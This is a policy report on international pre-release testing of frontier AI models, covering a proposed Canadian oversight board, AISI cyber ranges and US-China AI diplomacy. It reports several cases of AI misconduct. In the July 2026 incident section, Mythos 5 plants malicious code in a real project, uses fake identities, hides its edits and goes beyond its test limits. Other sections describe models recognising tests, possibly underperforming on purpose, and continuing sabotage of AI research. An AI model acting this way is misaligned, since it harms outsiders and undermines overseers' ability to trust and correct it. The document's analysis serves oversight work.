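A developer can let outsiders test a model without giving them a copy, by keeping it on its own computers and letting them send it tasks with the usual protections turned off. The August 2026 *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the institute as a "trusted testing partner" that can disable developers' filters. AISI's US counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the two governments' institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its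 public release. These arrangements are voluntary, and developers have a large say in how long testers get and how deeply they can look.

Choosing which dangers to test for is partly political. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems since 2023, in fields that include cyber attacks, chemistry and biology. Most governments would agree that a model should not help anyone make a pathogen. They would find it harder to agree on a test for disinformation, because they define it differently. A board with many members would probably have to start with a short list of dangers.

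To draw out a model's full ability, testers give it good tools, clear instructions and plenty of time. They also need many runs. Suppose that a model can complete a task on 22% of its attempts. The chance that it fails twelve times in a row is 0.78¹², or about 5%, so a tester who gave up after twelve failures would sometimes miss an ability that isn't even rare. If something happens in a fraction p of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

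runs = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For something that happens 1% of the time, that is about 300 runs.

Testers then compare the results with a threshold, which can take a lot of judgement, as OpenAI's safety framework shows. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when told only the goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said the model's early results were too strong to rule out this level. Somebody still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. A board would need to settle this before testing, or its members would argue about the definition while the developer waited.

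An international board could add most at the reporting step. An institute can already tell the developer and its own government what it found, and it can publish its findings. But a country without an institute may not learn of a dangerous ability until the public does.

The company usually makes the final decision on whether to release a model. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards in response to its own findings. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A 91.5% refusal rate may or may not be good enough for a model with these abilities, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision.

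AISI is a research organisation inside a British ministry and cannot order a delay. Germany's National Security Council decided in June to create a German institute. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that by September the government had not decided what should happen when the institute's researchers discover a serious risk. The European Union has more power on paper, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it.

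### The network of institutes

Canada could build an international testing system on the network that the institutes formed in 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was once called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

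The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice. They have also run joint tests of AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. The members ran these tests to learn how to test agents rather than to rate particular models.

This is useful preparation, but scientists use the network to agree on methods. Its published work does not include deciding whether a model is safe to release. China is not a member. Germany and Italy belong to the G7, where Solomon raised the idea of the board, but take part in the network only through the European Union.

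Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, argued for building on this kind of arrangement. He was responding to more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that had called for mandatory testing before release and a possible new international institution. He supported the testing but had doubts about the institution. A few companies control most of the computing power and expertise, so governments risk depending on those companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. He wanted many centres of expertise connected by common standards, similar to the way separate organisations run the internet together.

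He is right that a new headquarters would not increase the number of people who know how to test a model, but a network of scientists can't commit governments to act on a bad result. The institutes could write and run the tests, and a board of senior officials could decide how to respond.

### What AISI found in December 2026

On 1 December AISI published strong evidence that a government tester can detect a sudden increase in ability. The evidence came from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that models try to break into.

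In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI then built a series of harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports the results on the hardest of these, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

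Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each model started without a password for the network, on a machine that could reach it. The model had to take control of the research division's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints.

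| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | – | – |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, confirmed the 12 successful runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The two successful models did original security research during their runs, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools.

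The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking through the outer computers. This makes the result weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

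These faults matter less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start and still failed every time. Irregular, a private evaluator, also found a large but less dramatic improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on a set of real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. An all-or-nothing range can make progress look more sudden than it was, because a model that completes nine tenths of an attack scores the same as one that completes none of it. A board would want both kinds of test, one to show whether a model can complete an attack and one to show how quickly models are approaching that point.

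The board would also need a steady supply of new tests. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at Zero Energy every time, so the test in its present form cannot measure how much better the next model is. AISI published its findings after OpenAI had released both Astra models. The findings helped organisations prepare their defences, but they came too late for another country to use in asking for a delay to the release.

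### The July 2026 incident

A board that tests dangerous models can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. AISI came close to doing so in July 2026, when it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It had connected the models to the internet so they could download tools and had turned off developers' filters, as evaluators commonly did.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs. In nine of them, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI counted 17 such actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in one run.

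In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can use and suggest changes to. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also left public instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

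The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data started leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from its general security monitoring, and nothing was monitoring the test itself as it ran.

The set-up was partly to blame. In some runs, AISI had given faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible within the rules, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

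Other testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had told the models they had no internet connection when they did. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts but did not find the fourth until August.

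AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests before resuming most of the paused tests around the end of September (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI (2026) now says a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves.

A technology stability board would have to meet the same standard, which would make its tests less realistic, since a model cut off from the internet can't do everything a human attacker could. It would also have to decide who is responsible if a model under test attacks a computer in another country. The pause is also a reason to have several testers. If one central laboratory had done all the world's high-risk testing, companies could have released models for two months without that testing.

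### Models that recognise tests

AI models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, an ability O'Brien calls "evaluation awareness" in *Evaluation Awareness*. A model with this ability might do worse than it could on a test of dangerous skills, or appear more cooperative than it would be in ordinary use.

AISI's follow-up to the July incident shows how much this can complicate the results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) first replayed the incident with simulated tools that could not touch the real internet. They added 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

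They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and none of their runs respectively. But the newer models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or only better at recognising the test. Even if the 0.3% is accurate, a tester would need about 1,000 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing the behaviour once.

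Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the target was real.

The problem has grown since then. In 96% of cases, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested before release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. A board that relied on good behaviour in tests like these could approve a model that behaves differently after release.

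Test recognition is less of a problem for tests of ability. A model that takes over a well-defended network is able to do so, whether or not it recognized the test, though a model that fails might be deliberately underperforming. Järviniemi and colleagues advised evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model thinks its surroundings are simulated, because some models also think this in real use.

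Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to them. Evaluators who can examine a model's internal workings can look for signs that it recognises a test, even if those signs don't appear in its written reasoning. They can also adjust the model to see whether its behaviour changes. This is a good answer, although nobody has shown that it fully solves the problem. It also makes an international board harder to arrange, because developers guard a model's internal workings far more closely than its answers.

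### Danger inside the company

A company's own staff and systems may use a model long before its release. One of Anthropic's four incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After its own test, AISI also warned that harm may come from capable agents doing research inside an organisation, as well as from people who misuse public models. Even a perfect test on the day before release would come too late to prevent harm from this earlier internal use.

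The board could ask for the most important tests earlier, before a developer lets a new model work on the developer's own systems. AISI already has tests suited to this stage, including a group that checks whether models will sabotage AI research. AISI found no model that did so unprompted. But when it placed models in situations where sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time. A newer model, Opus 4.7, never did, though AISI cautioned that its methods were still in development and that models were increasingly recognizing when they were being tested.

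Moving the deadline would require much more from companies. A release is public, but outsiders can't easily tell when a developer starts using a model internally. The board would have to rely on developers to report it voluntarily or on national laws that require them to. Developers also keep changing a model at this stage, so testers might have to examine several versions.

### Models that anyone can download

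Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Users can then remove a model's safeguards. The best of these open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

AISI's tests without safeguards therefore overstate what an ordinary customer can do with a model that stays on the company's servers, and the board should also test how well the safeguards work. For a downloadable model, the same tests are a fair guide to what a hostile user could do. A refusal rate of 91.5% would offer little protection against someone who can retrain the model to stop refusing. So the board might reasonably set a lower capability threshold for models whose weights a company plans to publish.

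The board could not enforce that threshold on a developer in a country that stayed outside the system. But tests of the leading closed models would still give other countries time to prepare. If downloadable models were six months behind those models, for example, one with the abilities that AISI reported on 1 December could be available to everyone by June 2027. Once a model's weights are public, any institute can download and test it without the developer's permission, so testers could also tell governments whether it has those dangerous abilities.

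### Secrets and speed

Developers have good reason to worry about theft, because someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of a very expensive training run and can remove the safeguards. Testers can avoid most of this risk by leaving the weights with the developer. Test findings are harder to protect, because they could leak from any of the many governments represented on the board.

In the investigation of the July incident, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers from each organisation read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. A board could use the same approach with more levels of access. The institute that ran the test would know everything, software makers would learn which flaws to repair, and other governments would hear that a model had crossed a threshold and what kinds of systems were exposed. Those governments would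 have to trust a result they could not check, but a second institute could repeat the most important tests. AISI set a precedent for independent review by sharing its transcripts with METR.

The remaining difficulty is how quickly models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than a little under threefold. If a board took three months to agree on a set of tests, models could by then complete tasks about 50% longer than when it started.

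Running the tests need not take long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day, and an institute with enough computing power can do many runs at once. Building the tests, agreeing on thresholds and interpreting the results take longer, but a board could do the first two before a model was ready. It could give minor updates a short test and require the full set only if the score had risen sharply. But if ten institutes each insisted on testing every new model themselves, they could use up the weeks before release repeating the same work. Members would have to accept one another's results, as aviation authorities accept one another's licences.

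## Would the United States and China take part?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly agreed to join a technology stability board. President Trump rejected international control of AI in September 2026, and China has been promoting its own organisation. But that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and in November the US Treasury secretary said he expected them to compare ways of testing models before release. Canada wants the board to do similar work, but the two governments may see little reason to do it in a larger group.

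### The four-country appeal

When Carney met Emmanuel Macron in the French archipelago of Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon on 20 September, he said that France, Canada, the United States and China were at the forefront of AI and had to join forces to ensure proper regulation and make AI safe and effective. AFP's report of his remarks, published in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas as *França, Canadá, EUA e China devem "unir forças" por uma IA "segura"* (2026), does not mention a technology stability board. He may have pictured the four countries as the board's founders, or he may have been calling for cooperation in general.

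The official Canadian readout, *Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), is vaguer. It reports that the two leaders emphasised that leading AI nations, "of which Canada and France are two, must collaborate". Its passage on AI does not mention the United States, China, regulation or a board. Macron may not have endorsed the list of four, since governments tend to keep readouts to points that both leaders can accept, but that is a guess.

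Macron's reported remarks were about sovereignty. At his joint news conference with Carney, he called France and Canada "two great, independent nations who want to remain so" and promised closer ties on fishing, security and energy, according to another AFP story, *France's Macron, Canada's Carney announce closer ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Carney had in mind a threat from Trump, who six days earlier had posted a map of North America with the American flag spread over Canada, Greenland, Mexico and several French territories, including Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon. Trump has repeatedly talked of making Canada the 51st state. The European Union had just offered Canada the status of "associate member", which no country has held before. So Carney was inviting the United States to cooperate on AI at an event meant partly as a reply to its president.

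In his prepared remarks that day, Carney said that sovereignty now "requires secure access to AI", as well as to semiconductors, payment systems and vaccines (The News International's *Canada and France deepen ties on defence, AI, space and critical minerals*, 2026). This suggests a second motive for the appeal, since the United States had cut off foreign access to two leading models in June and a shared arrangement might make that harder to repeat.

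The four countries Carney listed would be a strange membership for a serious institution. Canada and France have respected researchers and some good AI companies, but American and Chinese developers build most of the leading models. Carney left out Britain, which has the best-known government testing institute and is home to Google DeepMind. He also left out Japan, Germany and Italy, whose G7 ministers Solomon would consult about the board two days later. Carney was probably just naming his host's country, his own and the two that matter most, not deciding who would belong.

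### Trump's speech at the United Nations

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump said his country "totally rejects" international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme". His quoted remarks do not mention Carney or the board, but they would apply to any international body with authority over American developers. He also announced that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence", which he thought "sounds much better", according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026).

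Trump's main reason for rejecting international regulation was economic. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", and that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice while continuing to lead the world in it (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also attacked the people giving the warnings, saying the same people had predicted that everyone would be dead in 12 years because of global warming.

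That comparison is based on a mistake. Trump was referring to a 2018 UN report, which projected that warming would pass an agreed limit in about 12 years. Borenstein (2026) noted in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the report did not predict everyone's death. Even a badly wrong climate forecast would not show whether an AI model can break into a computer network, which testers can check directly.

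Trump has a better argument when he relies on American law. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump wrote that his administration already had enormous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei by name. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported this and added that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of its Mythos model. The administration therefore accepts that a government may restrain an AI developer, but it objects to sharing that power with other countries.

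But American law can't protect the United States from a model a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download. It also doesn't entitle a Toronto hospital to a warning about an American model. Trump addressed neither problem in the passages the press quoted.

In February, months before Carney's call, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to EconoTimes. Yet the United States still belongs to a network of ten members whose AI institutes compare their testing methods, and American regulators still sit on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Trump withdrew the country from the World Health Organization in January 2026, but not from either of these bodies. The FSB can't give American regulators orders, which may be why Trump has not opposed it.

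Washington might therefore tolerate a board as weak as the FSB. Solomon made that harder by speaking of "regulation", the word American officials most dislike. If Canada wants the United States to join, it would do better to talk about testing methods and warnings, which the administration has been willing to discuss with China.

### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China had begun discussing AI before Carney made his proposal. Trump and Xi Jinping talked about regulating it when Trump visited China in May, and by July their officials were planning the Trump administration's first dialogue with China on AI (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The Biden administration had held one round of official AI talks with China in 2024.

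Xi then paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, starting the day after Trump's speech at the UN. The two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created. Some analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI dialogue could prove to be the summit's most consequential result.

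The two governments published slightly different versions of the deal. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but a board's members would need to agree on much harder definitions, such as what counts as a dangerous level of cyber ability.

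On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use the next round to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). He also said that they would keep competing (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

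Bessent's aim for testing resembles Solomon's description of the board's work. But comparing testing methods is much less intrusive than examining each other's models, since one side can explain how it tests a model without revealing what the model can do. Bessent also wanted each side to use the incident channel to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models, but the channel was unfinished. As of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

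This is the closest the United States has come to changing its position since the UN speech. The change is small, because Trump can talk to Xi without accepting that anyone else has a say over American companies. Still, it weakens the claim that the United States will not cooperate on AI safety at all.

The channel between the United States and China could make Carney's board seem unnecessary to the two governments whose developers matter most, but it leaves a gap for other countries. If a Chinese model started attacking foreign computer systems, Beijing might use the channel to warn Washington, but neither government has publicly promised to tell anyone else. Canada might hear through its close intelligence ties with the United States, while Kenya or Brazil might hear nothing. A board could pass such warnings to many countries at once if the two powers were willing to share them.

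### China's own organisation

China says it favours global governance of AI, but it has put forward its own body to organise it. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China suggested the city as its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the plan at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn and said AI should be a public good for the international community. China has presented the organisation as a way to coordinate rules and to stop a few countries and companies from monopolising the technology.

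China's proposed body would give more weight to development than the one Carney described, and would spread AI to countries that lack it. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at the same annual conference in July 2026. A government in Africa or South-East Asia might reasonably prefer cheap access to models over a seat on a board that tests them.

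The two bodies could coexist, since one could deal with access to AI and the other with its dangers. But China would have to explain to its partners why it was joining a body that Canada first took to the G7, which includes neither China nor any of those partners. China would find it easier to join if Canada invited it to help design the board.

When discussing AI oversight, Xi has spoken mainly of the United States and China, while Carney's appeal included four countries. According to the Chinese account of Xi's talks with Trump, which Stan reported in *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. He also said that, as the largest AI powers, they had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control (Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’*, 2026).

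China's record suggests that it will sign general principles more readily than the United States. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain in 2023, but only China signed the statement that closed the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Neither document required China to let foreigners examine its models. Neither country joined the 20-country statement on AI that Carney signed in September.

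Chinese developers are already used to testing before release. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment covers, among other things, whether the chatbot will produce politically forbidden content. No Western government would want a board to test for that. China and the West could more easily agree to test whether AI systems help users develop biological weapons, which threaten both.

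Mistrust is a further obstacle. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead, and predicted tighter American controls on Chinese AI. However, an article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising after the May summit. Both views may be right, because governments that expect to compete for decades have good reason to prevent accidents.

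### Carney's meeting with Xi

Carney met Xi in Shenzhen on 17 November, the day before the APEC summit at which he called for global governance of AI. According to EconoTimes's summary of the Canadian readout, the two leaders recognised AI's potential and risks and supported its safe development through international cooperation. They also promised to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, but set out no mechanism, coordinating body or timetable.

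The meeting between Carney and Xi was mainly about trade. Canada's press release, *Prime Minister Carney advances Canada's strategic partnership with China* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), has "trade, commerce, and culture" in its full title. The two leaders agreed to drop restrictions on more goods, according to *Carney meets with Chinese President Xi in Shenzhen, China* (Robertson, 2026). Carney wanted to sell more to China in sectors from agriculture to financial services, and both sides called for deeper ties while Canada's relations with the United States were strained (*Xi and Carney call for deeper ties*, ABC News, 2026). Because both leaders wanted closer ties, it was easy for them to say something friendly about AI, so the readout is weak evidence that China would join a board.

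The sentence could also cause trouble for Carney in Washington. Kratsios had said the United States totally rejects "global AI governance", and Carney had now promised to work with America's main rival to strengthen it. Carney met Trump in Shenzhen on 18 November, as Richardson (2026) reported in *CTV News in China*, but it isn't clear whether they discussed AI.

### What the board could do with both, one or neither

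The board's usefulness would depend heavily on which of the two powers joined. The table below is an inference from how the FSB works and where the leading developers are based. Canada has not published such an analysis.

| Members | Models within reach | What the board could probably do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both powers | Nearly all the leading ones | Pass on warnings, compare tests and agree on capability thresholds | Either power could block a decision |
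| The United States but not China | The most capable ones | Coordinate testing before release | No early view of Chinese models |
| China but not the United States | The leading Chinese ones | Examine Chinese models before anyone can download them | No American models except by the companies' consent |
| Neither | Those of a few smaller developers, and others by consent | Test published models and prepare defences | The companies or their governments could end access |

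If both countries joined, the board would have the widest reach and probably the weakest rules. If it copied the FSB, it would decide by consensus, so the United States and China would each have a veto. Neither would want the other to see detailed results on how well its own models attack computer networks. The board would probably become a larger version of the channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to, which would still be useful to the countries now outside that channel.

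A board that included the United States but not China could organise testing much more easily. Its members could build on the existing network of institutes, and it would look a lot like the US-led alliance that Amodei and Hassabis proposed in June. The usual objection, that testing would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up, is weaker if the testing period is fixed. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and every new model spends an extra month in testing before release. Their lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because they can work on the next model while testers examine the current one. An open-ended delay would set them back far more, and so would a rule that stopped them from using the model internally.

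The least likely outcome is that China joins and the United States does not, because Canada and its European partners would then be joining a Chinese-backed body that their main ally had refused to enter. Still, China's leading developers publish many of their models for download, so early access to those models would be valuable.

The remaining possibility is the one Canada may actually face, a board with neither power.

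### Starting without them

One argument for going ahead anyway is that AI companies can cooperate even if their governments don't join. Britain has no authority over Anthropic or OpenAI, but its institute tests their models because the companies agree to it. Altman and Amodei have both asked for more international cooperation than Trump wants. A board of willing countries could seek similar access and share what it learned with its members. Those members could also restrict models in their own markets, as the European Commission can already do in the EU under the AI Act without the approval of the developer's home government.

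The board could also do useful work without access to unreleased models, such as collecting incident reports, testing models that anyone can download, and helping hospitals and power companies fix their software. The FSB is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because its predecessor started with the G7 in 1999 and China got a seat only in 2009.

The Forum's history, though, is a precedent for starting without China but not without the United States, which was a founding member. A board without the United States would lack authority over most frontier models, including the ones that caused the alarm in September. The US government could presumably also stop companies from giving a foreign board early access, much as it restricted foreign customers in June.

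Canada would also be vulnerable to American pressure. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's planned tax on large technology companies, and Carney's government dropped the tax within days. American officials could respond the same way to a testing requirement for American models. The EU has a larger market and could resist for longer, which is one practical reason for Carney to want its support.

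Canada has led an agreement without the great powers before. In 1997 it hosted the signing of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, China and Russia have never joined. More than 160 countries joined, and the United States for some years limited its own use of the mines largely to the Korean Peninsula, so a treaty can influence a country that refuses to sign it. But the landmine treaty's members gave up their own weapons, whereas most members of an AI board would be trying to restrain companies based elsewhere. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. An AI board's members might also leave if they thought its rules were helping a rival.

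Canada could reasonably start without China and leave a seat open for it. Starting without the United States makes sense only for a more modest body that shares warnings and helps its members defend themselves, and that does not claim to oversee frontier AI. If companies let this body test their models, American officials might gradually come to prefer joining, because they would otherwise have no say in how it tested American products.

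Somebody would have to persuade the United States and China to join. When reporters asked Solomon on 23 September whether Canada was taking a leadership role, he suggested that it wasn't, according to BNN Bloomberg. The G20 would be a natural place to seek agreement, since both countries are members and its leaders created the FSB. The United States is due to host the G20 summit in December 2026, which makes agreement there unlikely, but Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and plans to focus on AI.

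Canada could also wait for the next American president, who would take office in January 2029, but the technology would be very different by then. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow more than thirtyfold in two years.

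## What did other governments and the United Nations do with the idea?

No other government appears to have endorsed a technology stability board by name, and no G7 or G20 text published by early December 2026 seems to mention one. But since September, governments and the UN have started four initiatives that partly overlap with the idea. Canada signed two of them, a call for an international institution on AI and a declaration in Paris on testing and incident reports. The UN secretary-general and the British prime minister have each announced a plan for 2027.

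### Solomon's talks

Almost everything public about Evan Solomon's talks comes from Solomon. He said he had spoken to other G20 countries about AI safety on Friday 18 September and to his G7 counterparts about the board on Tuesday 22 September. The Canadian Press story carried by BNN Bloomberg doesn't name the ministers or include a reaction from any of them. It is unclear whether Solomon also raised the board with the G20 countries. The G20 includes China and Russia, so he may have preferred to raise it with closer allies first.

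G7 leaders had already pledged on 17 June to cooperate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI models, according to a Reuters report in B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to American models. B.T. noted that the G7 has no formal powers. It had none in 1999 either, when its finance ministers and central bank governors set up the forum that became the Financial Stability Board (FSB), so the lack of them wouldn't prevent it from starting a board for AI.

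The G7's digital and technology ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people online. The meeting produced a chair's statement on frontier AI that included the option of setting up a high-level group of specialists, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. This is the closest the G7 is known to have come to Canada's proposal. Such a group could grow into a board, as the Forum did, but it could also meet a few times and stop. The chair, France in 2026, issues this kind of statement in its own name, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than a text adopted by all seven governments.

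The other governments could have stayed silent without rejecting the board, since Canada had published no draft and ministers rarely comment on a proposal before they have seen one. But on 3 December, ten weeks after the G7 talks, Karadeglija still described the board as something Carney and Solomon were pushing. If another G7 country had agreed to sponsor it, Canada would have had good reason to announce that.

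### The call for an international institution

On Monday 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published the full text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the statement that Carney signed. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) gives the same date. The Canadian Press dated the statement to Tuesday 22 September, when the Dutch government released it and Donald Trump addressed the UN. The statement was therefore public before Trump spoke and was not a reply to his speech.

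The original list has 22 signatures from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The statement stayed open to other leaders, and more than 30 countries eventually supported it.

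Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the original list, and only eight of the 20 countries have seats on the FSB. The group had members on five continents but little direct authority over the companies that build the leading models.

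The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
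3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

AFP described this as a call for binding safety measures, which goes a little further than the text. The signatories wanted mandatory testing, but they asked companies for it and did not say governments should pass laws to enforce it.

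The statement includes both tasks Canada proposed for the board, but the signatories assigned neither to the new institution. Governments would directly handle the work most like the FSB's, which is coordinating standards and sharing incident reports. Companies and outside evaluators would do the pre-release testing that Solomon wanted from the board.

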